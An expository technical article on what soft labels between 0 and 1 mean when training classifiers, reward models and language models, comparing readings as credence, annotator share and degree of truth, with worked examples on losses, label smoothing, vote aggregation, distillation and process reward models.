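# Soft labels for language models: uncertainty, disagreement or partial truth

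## Three readings of a label between 0 and 1

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that a machine-learning model is trained to reproduce, in place of a plain yes or no. For a question with several possible answers, the soft label is a set of such numbers that sum to 1. Researchers use soft labels to train image classifiers, detectors of sarcasm and rudeness, and the models behind chat assistants, including reward models, which score an assistant's responses to steer its training. The number is easy to store and train on, but its meaning is less clear. A 0.7 beside a statement may record how sure somebody is that the statement is true, what fraction of a group accepted it, or the degree to which it is true, just as a man can be more or less tall. Machine-learning researchers often call all three "uncertainty".

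### Targets and outputs

In supervised learning, a model learns from pairs of an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and a target, the answer its output should match. People usually supply the targets. During training, a computer calculates a penalty, called the loss, for the mismatch between the output and the target, and adjusts the model's internal parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After enough pairs, the model gives usable outputs for inputs that nobody has labelled.

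A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each possible answer, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The formula raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For a question with two answers, scores of 0.85 for "yes" and 0 for "no" become 0.70 and 0.30. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) interprets such a number as the probability that the model's answer is correct. This is one of several readings, and the arithmetic does not require it. Valdenegro-Toro also points out that numbers between 0 and 1 count as probabilities only once someone can give them a probabilistic interpretation.

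A language model works the same way with a much longer list of answers. For any stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A developer who wants a yes-or-no judgement can compare the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", add a small classifying layer on top of the model, or ask the model to write a percentage. The model generates a written percentage, such as "70%", as text, so it may differ from the probabilities the other two methods give.

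A hard label assigns 1 to one answer and 0 to every other. In Valdenegro-Toro's illustration with three classes, the hard label is [1, 0, 0] and a soft label for the same example might be [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. Hard labels are the usual choice, including in ordinary language-model pretraining, where the target is the token that came next in the text. Valdenegro-Toro counts them among the causes of overconfidence because they push a model's outputs towards 0 and 1, even in cases the model will get wrong.

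The decimals in some soft labels don't come from human judgement. In label smoothing, a developer discourages extreme outputs by taking a small part of a hard label, typically 0.1, and spreading it evenly over all the classes, so that [1, 0, 0] becomes roughly [0.93, 0.03, 0.03]. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, so its targets reflect the teacher's confidence. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a comparison of ways to train on annotators' votes, distinguishes this confidence from the votes, which it treats as a record of ambiguity in the task.

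*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) describes how earlier researchers got soft labels from people. They either pooled single votes from several annotators or asked each annotator for a numerical likelihood. Either method can produce a label of 0.7.

### A bridge, a rude reply and a man of 178 cm

Suppose that a dataset holds three statements, each with the target 0.7.

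A labeller might be 70% sure that a certain bridge opened before 1900 because its ironwork looks Victorian in a photograph. Philosophers call this number a credence, or degree of belief, which measures from 0 to 1 how sure someone is that a statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* contrasts full belief, which a person either has or lacks, with partial belief, which comes in strengths. Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* gives "All bachelors are unmarried" as its example of a credence of 1. The 0.7 describes the labeller's belief, since the bridge opened on a particular day and the statement is either true or false. More evidence would therefore change the credence. A newspaper report of the opening from 1893 would bring it close to 1, and a foundation stone from 1904 would bring it close to 0. Two labellers with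 different evidence can also hold different credences without either having made a mistake.

Ten annotators judge whether a reply in an online discussion is rude, and seven say it is. The annotator share, the fraction who gave that label, is therefore 0.7. All ten read the same words, and each may be entirely sure of the verdict. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators that do not come from slips of attention. Plank thinks that assuming one true answer makes sense for a question such as "What is the capital of Italy?" but often makes no sense for "Is this comment toxic?"

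The share also depends on who the annotators are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. A panel with more people from these groups might well change the share from seven out of ten to nine out of ten for the same reply. Adding more annotators of the same sort instead makes the share steadier. If 70% of a population would call the reply rude, the share from a random panel of 10 will typically miss that figure by about 0.14, and the share from a panel of 1,000 by about 0.014. The share settles near 0.7, whereas a credence about the bridge would move toward 0 or 1 as the evidence came in.

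The last statement is that a certain man is tall. He is 178 cm, everyone involved knows it, and a grader gives him 0.7 for "tall". This label is a degree of truth, which is how far a statement is true on theories that allow values between wholly false (0) and wholly true (1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes the values in between as partial truth. The man is a borderline case because "tall" neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to apply, although the relevant facts are known. Égré's encyclopedia article *Vagueness* (2026) gives the example of a man of 180 cm and holds that there is no absolute answer to whether he should be called tall. Measuring the man again would not change his label, but a man of 192 cm would get something near 1, and one of 163 cm something near 0.

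A different comparison group would change it as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on vagueness, points out that a height of 1.8 metres is tall in one population and not in another. So the 0.7 for 178 cm is partly a stipulation about whose usage the grader has in mind. Égré draws an S-shaped curve for "tall" with its midpoint at 180 cm, and on that curve a man of 178 cm would come out at only about 0.34. (Égré's curve gives the probability that a height exceeds a shifting threshold. Whether that is the same thing as a degree of truth, and whether degrees of truth exist at all, are matters on which theories of vagueness differ.)

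People easily distinguish degree from certainty in ordinary speech. As the forum post *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic* observes, someone who calls the Leaning Tower of Pisa "extremely short" does not mean that they are extremely sure it is short.

The three numbers can also differ within a single case. Ten labellers who are each 70% sure about the bridge will all tick yes if they must choose yes or no and each picks the likelier answer. The annotator share is then 1.0, although each labeller's credence is still 0.7. Ten people who agree that "tall" is true of the man to degree 0.7 might vote ten to nil or seven to three, depending on the degree of truth each requires for a yes. Someone who has seen the tally for the rude reply can have a credence close to 1 that the annotator share is 0.7.

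A degree of truth can be defined in terms of disagreement. In voting semantics, a statement's truth value is the proportion of people who accept it. This definition needs defending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, without further assumptions about the voters, these proportions behave like probabilities and lack the logical structure that fuzzy logic requires of degrees of truth.

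### One word for several numbers

Real datasets rarely keep the three readings separate. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm in Yoruba, averages the verdicts of three annotators on each item, so the only possible soft labels are 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1. The annotators were unanimous on 83.9% of the items. The paper describes the split votes on the other 16.1% as capturing "genuine uncertainty" about how to interpret sarcasm. But the labels are shares of annotators, and each annotator cast one whole vote, whether they felt torn or had no doubt.

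Pavlovic and colleagues tried to record annotators' doubt. They had 480 people look at images of digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9, with about six people per image. They avoided asking for percentages because, as they report from cognitive science, people are poor at putting numbers on their own confidence. In one of their two weighting schemes, "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", so an annotator who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes two-thirds to 4 and one-third to 9. The researchers then average over annotators. If all six people give those answers, the soft label is 0.67 for 4 and 0.33 for 9. The label is the same if four people see only a 4 and two see only a 9. The average is a reasonable training target in either case, but the individual answers are needed to tell whether the annotators were unsure or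 divided.

Some work on emotion uses labels that are closer to degrees of truth. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) tests soft targets that give more weight to more intense emotions, so mild irritation and fury can get different numbers for "anger". Intensity is a matter of degree even when everyone agrees about it. Yet this paper too treats the targets as encoding uncertainty.

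The technical terms for uncertainty do not settle how to read such a label. Specialists distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the data and does not shrink. Valdenegro-Toro classes disagreement between annotators as aleatoric. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models should learn the full spread of votes, uses the phrase "genuine epistemic uncertainty" for such disagreement. "Epistemic" fits the paper's own example poorly, because if one reader finds a request polite and another finds it neutral, there may be no missing fact that would bring them to agree. "Aleatoric" avoids that problem, but it groups the seven-to-three split with sensor noise and mistaken labels, as if the votes were scattered around a correct answer that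 someone could in principle look up.

### Being told "70%"

Calibration is agreement between the numbers a model gives and what those numbers ought to match. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of every hundred days with a 70% forecast, and if rain is also about as frequent as forecast on the 20% and 90% days. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one dry day after a 70% forecast shows very little. Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Researchers have more exact measures of calibration, but all of them need a reference standard to check the numbers against, such as a record of whether it rained.

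A prediction about the bridge can be checked against its opening date. A prediction about the rude reply can be checked against at least two things, the majority vote and the vote share. The majority called the reply rude, so a model that outputs 0.7 looks too hesitant by the first standard, but it is exactly right by the second. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) credits Baan and colleagues with identifying the underlying problem that conventional calibration conflates a model's confidence with variation among people. No later event will show whether the man of 178 cm was tall.

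When an assistant answers "70%", the right response depends on which reading applies. If the number expresses uncertainty about the date on a plaque for the bridge, there is a three-in-ten chance that the date is wrong, and the person drafting the plaque should look it up. If it expresses disagreement among annotators about the reply, the person about to post it has nothing to look up and should consider who will read it and whether those readers resemble the annotators. If it expresses the degree to which a man is tall, a casting director who needs a tall extra would be better served by his height in centimetres. A director who mistook the 70% for a chance might send somebody to measure him, even though his height was already on file.

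Perspective API scores online comments for several attributes. The main one is toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A score of 0.8 is supposed to mean that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic, but moderators can easily mistake it for a measure of how toxic the comment is. A mild discourtesy that nearly everyone notices can score higher than a vicious allusion that only half the readers understand, so a moderator who starts with the highest scores will deal with the discourtesy first.

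Developers who train a language model or a reward model on numbers like these adopt a reading whether or not they mean to. Should a 0.7 in the training data represent uncertainty, disagreement or partial truth, and what should they check the trained model's 0.7 against?

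## Why the training loss cannot tell the readings apart

The usual loss for a yes-or-no question is binary cross-entropy. It depends only on the target and the model's output, so a target of 0.7 has the same effect whether it came from a hesitant labeller, a divided panel or a judgement that "this man is tall" is partly true.

### From the loss to the gradient

Write t for the target and p for the model's output for "yes". The loss is

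L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p),

with natural logarithms. For a hard label of 1, only the first term remains. The loss is then 0.11 if the model outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. For a soft label of 0.7, the formula adds 70% of the penalty for a "yes" to 30% of the penalty for a "no".

Training changes p by way of the logit z, which is the raw score for "yes" when the score for "no" is 0. The softmax turns it into p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where exp(z) means e to the power z. It follows that log p − log(1 − p) = z and that −log(1 − p) = log(1 + exp(z)), so the loss simplifies to

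L = log(1 + exp(z)) − tz.

The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast L rises as z rises. The first term has the slope exp(z)/(1 + exp(z)), which is p again, and the second has the slope t. Therefore

dL/dz = p − t.

Training moves z against the slope. If the output is below the target, z goes up, and if it is above, z goes down. The slope is zero only where p = t. With more than two classes the result is the same for each class, output minus target, as *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) notes in its account of training an image classifier. (The lowest possible loss on a soft label is not zero. At 0.7 it is 0.61, so a loss that stays high on such data needn't mean that training has failed.)

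Suppose an untrained model outputs 0.5 for each of the three examples (the Victorian-looking bridge, the rude reply and the man of 178 cm). The target is 0.7 in each case, so each gradient is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The resulting change to the model's parameters also depends on the statement's wording, but not on whether the 0.7 measures uncertainty, disagreement or partial truth.

### One label of 0.7 or ten votes

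In the simplified formula, t appears once, multiplied by z, so for a fixed output the plot of L against t is a straight line. Averaging the heights of a straight line at several points gives its height at the average point. The average loss over several labels for one input therefore equals the loss for their mean.

The rude reply can enter the training data as one soft label of 0.7 or as ten hard labels, seven of them 1 and three of them 0. At an output of 0.5, each label of 1 gives a gradient of −0.5 and each label of 0 gives +0.5, for an average of −0.2. The soft label also gives −0.2. At an output of 0.9, the hard labels give seven gradients of −0.1 and three of +0.9, which average +0.2, and the soft label gives the same. In both versions, the average loss is lowest at an output of 0.7, where it is 0.61.

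*Same Target, Different Basins* proves the general case, in which a developer draws hard labels at random in proportion to the annotators' votes. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for preferences between two responses. The first paper also tests the result on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about fifty human votes each. One classifier trained on the vote shares, and another trained on a single vote per photograph, redrawn before every pass through the data. Their average cross-entropy against the vote shares on held-out photographs was 0.510 and 0.505 respectively, a difference well within the variation between runs. A classifier trained on majority votes scored 0.728. When the researchers shuffled the vote shares among the photographs before drawing labels, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. The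 labels for each input must therefore have the correct mean, but the classifier can train on that mean directly or on single votes drawn repeatedly.

The match holds for the gradient averaged over the ten votes. If a developer adds them up instead, the reply gets ten times the weight of the bridge, which matters because both examples adjust the same parameters.

### A dataset with several sources

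If a dataset mixes sources, the best output for an input is the mean of all its labels. Suppose three teams label the rude reply. The first is 90% sure that the writer meant to insult someone. The second polls a panel, and 70% of its members call the reply rude. The third grades how rude the reply is and gives it 0.5, since the wording is fairly mild. With equal weights, the best output is 0.7. It is hard to say what this number measures, because it averages a credence about the writer's intentions, a share of annotators and a degree of truth.

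The best output, 0.7, also equals the panel's share, so a developer who checks the model against the panel will find an exact match. If the first team had said 0.5 and the third 0.9, the best output would still be 0.7. Since both datasets lead to the same output, no test on outputs alone can tell them apart. More data won't help, because it only brings the output closer to the same mean. The mean also depends on how many labels each team supplies. If the third team in the original data supplies twice as many as each of the others, the target falls to 0.65.

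Such a mixture is easy to make by accident. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) compares one annotator's personal probabilities with a panel's vote shares, and both have the same format, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who later merges the files has to record each label's source, because the numbers don't show it.

### Changing the loss

Squared error, (p − t)², also has its minimum at the mean. Averaged over several labels, it equals the squared distance from p to their mean plus the variance of the labels, which the model's output cannot change. Under mild conditions, a loss targets the mean only if it has the form φ(t) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(t − p) for some convex function φ (Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). The part that depends on the output is linear in t, so any loss that targets the mean, like cross-entropy, trains the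 model the same way on any sets of labels with the same mean.

Predicting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, |p − t|. With seven labels of 1 and three of 0, the median is 1, so absolute error trains the model to predict 1, just as it would if all ten labels were 1. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who predicted 0.05 every day had a slightly lower absolute error than one who knew the true mean for each day (0.96 against 0.97), but a much higher squared error.

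The same thing happens with three classes. Suppose annotators' votes are split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest when the output is also (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that, for a single hard label, the absolute error summed over the classes is 2 − 2u, where u is the output for the labelled class. Averaged over the votes, this error is 1.08 at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) but 0.80 at (1, 0, 0), so the model minimizes it by putting all the probability on the first class. Some developers want this, because the winning class stays the same when a modest number of labels are random mistakes. But Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that losses of this type don't guarantee calibrated outputs, even with unlimited data.

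The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and their order matters. The forward version sums t log(t/p) over the classes, where t is the target probability and p is the model's. It equals cross-entropy minus a quantity that depends only on the target, so it trains the model in the same way as cross-entropy. The reverse version, which some developers use in distillation, sums p log(p/t). Singh and colleagues state that for the target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is lowest at (1, 0, 0). This is wrong for a model that can output any three probabilities. Reverse KL is 0 at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and 0.51 at (1, 0, 0), and *SelecTKD* (2025) proves that the exact match is the only minimum.

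Reverse KL can still make a model collapse onto one class when something prevents it from matching the target. A proposition in *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, covers the extreme case, in which the model must put all its probability on one component of the target. The reverse KL is then minus the logarithm of that component's weight, here 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30, so it is lowest for the heaviest component. Ordinary models are less restricted, but they use the same parameters for many inputs and can't match every target. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) studied this with a small artificial model that had too few parameters for its 2,048 inputs. Forward KL left the model's outputs more spread out than the targets. Reverse KL usually left them more concentrated, but it also spread them out once the task became hard enough.

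A bad starting point can also keep a model trained with reverse KL near a collapse. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) derives the gradients for forward and reverse KL, and the reverse gradient for each class is multiplied by the model's current output for that class. Reverse KL therefore restores a class slowly when the model has nearly ruled it out. At an output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the forward gradient for the second class is −0.29, but the reverse gradient is only about −0.04.

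The table gives the best output for "yes" under each loss, for three sets of labels that all have a mean of 0.7.

| Labels for one input | Cross-entropy or squared error | Absolute error | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Seven labels of 1, three of 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | none (infinite for every output) |
| Seven labels of 0.85, three of 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

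Absolute error and reverse KL do depend on how the labels spread around their mean, but not on what the labels measure. Every entry in the last row would be the same whether the labels were ten people's credences about the bridge or ten graders' degrees of truth for "tall".

### Label smoothing

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced label smoothing to keep a classifier's logits from growing ever further apart when the target is exactly 1. The method multiplies the hard label by 1 − ε and adds ε/K to each of the K classes. With the paper's 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. Label smoothing reduced the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

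For a yes-or-no question, the same ε turns every 1 into 0.95 and every 0 into 0.05. (*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) writes these targets as 1 − ε and ε, so its ε is half as large.) An obvious insult and a comment that the labeller puzzled over both get 0.95 if the labeller ticked yes. The developer chose the 0.05 before looking at either comment. Smoothing a label that is already soft pulls it towards an even split, so 0.7 becomes 0.68 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.57, 0.30, 0.12).

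Careless labelling can have the same effect. Olmin and Lindsten show that if annotators pick a wrong class at random at a fixed rate, the output that minimises cross-entropy moves towards an even split by the same formula. With two answers and 5% of labels flipped, 0.7 again becomes 0.68. In a small demonstration with 20% of labels flipped, the model still classified 98.4% of clean test points correctly, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on clean labels, but its outputs were visibly less certain.

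Smoothing can still be useful as a correction applied to every example alike. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that language models became overconfident on multiple-choice questions after instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches them to follow requests. Smoothing the targets during that stage reduced calibration error and barely affected accuracy. The benefit was clear for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but much weaker for the 3 billion and 1 billion versions. The researchers attribute this to small models with large vocabularies being less able to produce very concentrated outputs, which leaves less overconfidence to correct.

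### Few votes, and votes with the same mean

Soft labels and votes are equivalent only on average, and real panels are small. If 70% of a population would call the reply rude, the gradient from one randomly chosen person's vote has a standard deviation of 0.46, and a panel of ten can easily set the target at 0.6 or 0.8. The variance of a single vote is t(1 − t), which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous population. A labeller's stated credence of 0.7 has no such sampling error, though the labeller may have judged it badly.

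This noise affects training. *Same Target, Different Basins* cut the CIFAR-10H data to five votes per photograph and compared two classifiers. The one trained on vote shares scored 0.586 against the full vote distribution, and the one trained on freshly drawn votes scored 0.560, where lower is better. Drawn votes also did better with 10, 25 and 50 votes per photograph, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With the full vote distributions, the two methods scored nearly the same but reached different parameter settings. Neither result helps to identify a reading, because a developer can draw random hard labels from a credence or a degree of truth as easily as from a vote share.

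The mean also hides how the labels were spread, as with the ambiguous digits. If the bridge's 0.7 comes from seven labellers who are certain of "yes" and three who are certain of "no", at least three of them are badly mistaken, and someone should check the labellers' evidence. A second-order target, which records a spread of soft labels instead of one average, would preserve the split. It would still not show which reading applies, because ten graders scoring how tall a man is could give the same ten numbers.

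## Soft labels as degrees of belief

If a soft label is a credence, the question has a right answer, as the one about the bridge does, and the label gives the probability of that answer. This reading also fits a language model's own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has written an answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is 0 or 1, though a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain.

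A credence is therefore held by a particular person or model. The holder might be the annotator, a teacher model that supplies the labels, or the model in training, and each may have different evidence about the same bridge.

### Whose evidence the label reflects

Suppose a labeller working from photographs gives each of 200 bridges a 0.7 probability of having opened before 1900. The labeller is well calibrated on these bridges, since 140 of them did. The model in training also sees the builder's name, which the labeller did not see. One firm built 100 of the bridges, and 95 of those opened before 1900. Another firm built the rest, and only 45 of those did. The builder's name would justify outputs of 0.95 for the first firm's bridges and 0.45 for the second's, but cross-entropy against the labels trains the model to output 0.7 for all 200.

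The model passes a calibration test on the full set, since the statement is true for 70% of the bridges. A test on the first firm's bridges alone shows that 0.7 is far too low. The same error appears in ordinary use if people happen to ask mostly about that firm. If nine questions in ten are about its bridges, the statement is true 90% of the time when the model outputs 0.7.

It does less harm when the labeller knows more than the model, at least with yes-or-no labels. If an archivist who has read all the opening dates labels 140 bridges as 1 and 60 as 0, the model still learns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45 for the two groups, because cross-entropy averages the labels over the cases that the model cannot tell apart. It does more harm when the archivist also writes how sure they are. A model that imitates "It opened in 1887, I'm certain" learns to add "I'm certain" to every date, including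 the ones it has to guess. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* attributes the miscalibration of models that imitate human experts to this kind of gap in knowledge.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) finds the same problem in on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for text that the student has written. The teacher often has extra material, such as a correct solution, and the student learns the teacher's certainty without seeing that material. The extra material also tends to come from successful attempts, so the training target overstates how often the student will succeed on its own.

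### From votes to a credence

Ten annotators vote on whether the bridge opened before 1900, and seven say yes. The annotator share is 0.7, but the credence that these votes support depends on how reliable the annotators are. Suppose that each is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, that their errors are independent, and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the true answer is yes, seven people were right and three were wrong, and if it is no, the reverse happened. The odds in favour of yes are therefore

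(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.2⁷ × 0.8³) = (0.8 / 0.2)⁴ = 4⁴ = 256 to 1,

which is a credence of 256/257, or 0.996. A developer who trains on 0.7 as the probability that the answer is yes throws away most of what the votes reveal. The two numbers agree only if the annotators are right about 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. At 60% the credence is 0.84.

The two vote counts affect the result only through their difference. A vote of 4 to 0 also gives odds of 256 to 1, and so does a vote of 52 to 48, where the annotator share is 0.52. (If annotators were right 80% of the time, 100 of them would almost never split that closely, so such a split is a reason to doubt the 80%.) The result also depends on the prior odds. If only one in ten such bridges opened before 1900, the odds fall to 256/9, or about 28 to 1, and the credence falls to 0.97.

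The developer seldom knows the 80% in advance. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) describes a method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, that infers the annotators' error rates together with the right answers. The method can start with the majority votes as provisional answers. It uses them to estimate a separate error rate for each annotator and each true answer, uses those rates to recompute the credence for every item, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If an annotator says yes to 90% of the old bridges and 40% of the newer ones, a yes from that annotator multiplies the odds that a bridge is old by 2.25, and a no divides them by 6.

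Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, compared Dawid–Skene credences with plain vote shares and two other kinds of soft label. They trained classifiers on four language tasks and tested them on data from sources other than the training data's. No kind of label was best on every task. Dawid–Skene labels did well for tagging parts of speech and detecting toxicity, but badly for two tasks with fewer than 1,000 training examples each, where there may have been too little data to estimate the annotators' error rates.

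Another method applies a softmax to the vote counts. For seven votes to three, it gives odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and a label of 0.98. Dawid–Skene gives the same label if the annotators are each right 73% of the time, so a developer who uses the softmax assumes this accuracy without measuring it.

All these calculations fail if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose four of the seven yes-voters copied another one. Three independent votes then remain on each side, and the credence drops from 0.996 to 0.5.

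Shared evidence can cause larger errors than copying. Suppose a quarter of the bridges are deceptive: a later bridge has Victorian-looking ironwork, or a Victorian bridge looks later. Annotators are right 95% of the time on ordinary bridges and 35% of the time on deceptive ones, which averages to 80%. A seven-to-three vote is rare on ordinary bridges but common on deceptive ones, where the majority is usually wrong. If the vote is seven to three that a bridge opened before 1900, the credence that it did is therefore only 0.17. Later versions of the Dawid–Skene method estimate how difficult each item is, which helps when hard items make people guess. A version in which difficulty can only lower accuracy to 50% would still fail on the deceptive bridges, where accuracy is lower than that.

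### Asking people for probabilities

A more direct way to get a credence is to ask people for one. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They had crowd workers use a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, instead of choosing one of the usual labels (entailment, contradiction or neutral). The slider had 10,000 steps, with finer control near 0 and 1, because people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than between 50% and 51%. Two or three people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers. They collected labels for 61,597 pairs and trained a model on them with cross-entropy.

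The probabilities distinguish between cases that the usual labels group together. Given that a man is singing into a microphone, three hypotheses had all been labeled "neutral", but the annotators put the probability that he is performing on stage at 84%, that he is performing in a bar at 14%, and that he is singing the national anthem in a crowded stadium at 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues say they are concerned with the uncertainty of the inference, not disagreement between people. Averaging the ratings still mixes the two, as it did with the ambiguous digits. Whether to average depends on whether the raters share the same evidence. These annotators had all read the same two sentences, so a second rating of 0.7 is no reason to go above 0.7. But if two people each reach 0.7 about the bridge from unrelated clues, the odds multiply (again assuming even prior odds), and the combined credence is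 0.84.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.63 with the averaged human ratings on the test set, compared with 0.70 for a new set of human ratings on a similar sample. Both figures measure agreement with people, not whether hypotheses rated 84% are true 84% of the time.

A successor, *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026), extends the task to audio and video. Four annotators watched news footage and estimated the probability that a claim was true, for 2,526 video-claim pairs. The guidelines describe 60–80% as "likely true", which fits reading the numbers as credences. But they also tell annotators to choose 0% if the video is completely unrelated to the claim. For example, footage of lava crossing a road is irrelevant both to the claim that the governor visited the area that day and to its negation. Both would get 0%, although one of them must be true and credences in the two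 should add up to 100%. At this end of the scale, the number measures how much the video supports the claim.

Teacher models produced the labels for the audio and video training data, and each label is the average of five answers. In the instructions to those models, the 60–80% band means "strong partial support", but for audio and video the models then have to give the probability that the statement is true. A clip that clearly confirms half of a claim could reasonably get 0.5 for partial support, but if it also rules out the other half, the probability that the whole claim is true is 0. The trained 3-billion-parameter model had a lower squared error against human ratings than a model ten times its size on both text and video, but it may have become good at predicting a mixture of credence and support.

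### Borrowing a teacher's probabilities

Distillation usually trains the student to minimise the forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that this transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right 60% of the time, a student that copies it perfectly is equally overconfident, and a student that assigns the same probability but is right less often is even more so.

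*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The teacher's average confidence in its chosen answers was 74.5%, but only 44.7% of those answers were right. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the teacher's internal activations as input, to predict the right answers. The probe averaged 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy, and a student trained on its probabilities averaged 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. So the teacher's activations held better evidence about the answers than its output probabilities did, although the second student's labels came from a probe trained on the right answers.

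A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the teacher's raw scores by a constant before the softmax to make the probabilities less extreme. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) argues that the softened targets can still be too sharp and pass the teacher's mistakes on. The teacher's calibration may even matter more than its accuracy. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained two small image classifiers with 17 different teachers. The teachers' calibration error accounted for about 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, and the teachers' own accuracy for only 68% and 56%. The paper's explanation is that a less overconfident teacher acts as a better label smoother. That would make the soft labels useful even where they are poor credences about the particular image. (Preference probabilities generated by a language model are teacher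 labels too.)

### Step labels from sampled continuations

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a line of algebra, instead of only the final answer. Human labels for single steps are expensive, so developers often use Monte Carlo estimation. A language model writes several continuations from the step, and a program checks how many reach the known correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual labels. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 if none does. If two of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

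The 0.25 is a reasonable estimate of the probability that this completer will reach the right answer from here, but it is a poor guide to whether the step itself is correct. A correct first step in a very hard problem may get 0.25, and a mistake that the completer usually notices and fixes may get 0.6. A stronger completer would produce different numbers for the same steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that predict whether the final answer will be right and for models that predict whether a step is correct.

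*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared hard and soft labels directly, with eight continuations per step. On 3 million training examples, the two performed about equally well. The researchers then kept only the 1.5 million examples where a language model judge agreed with the Monte Carlo labels about where the first error was. On these, hard labels were clearly better, both for picking the best of eight solutions and for finding the first wrong step.

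Zhang and colleagues give two reasons: a step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.25 on a correct step is misleading, and eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50%, the share from eight continuations will typically miss it by about 18 percentage points. The filter probably also helped the hard labels, because it removed examples where they disagreed with the judge but left the effect of difficulty in the soft labels. The result is good evidence against using the completer's success rate as a credence that the step is correct, but it is little evidence about soft labels that estimate the right thing.

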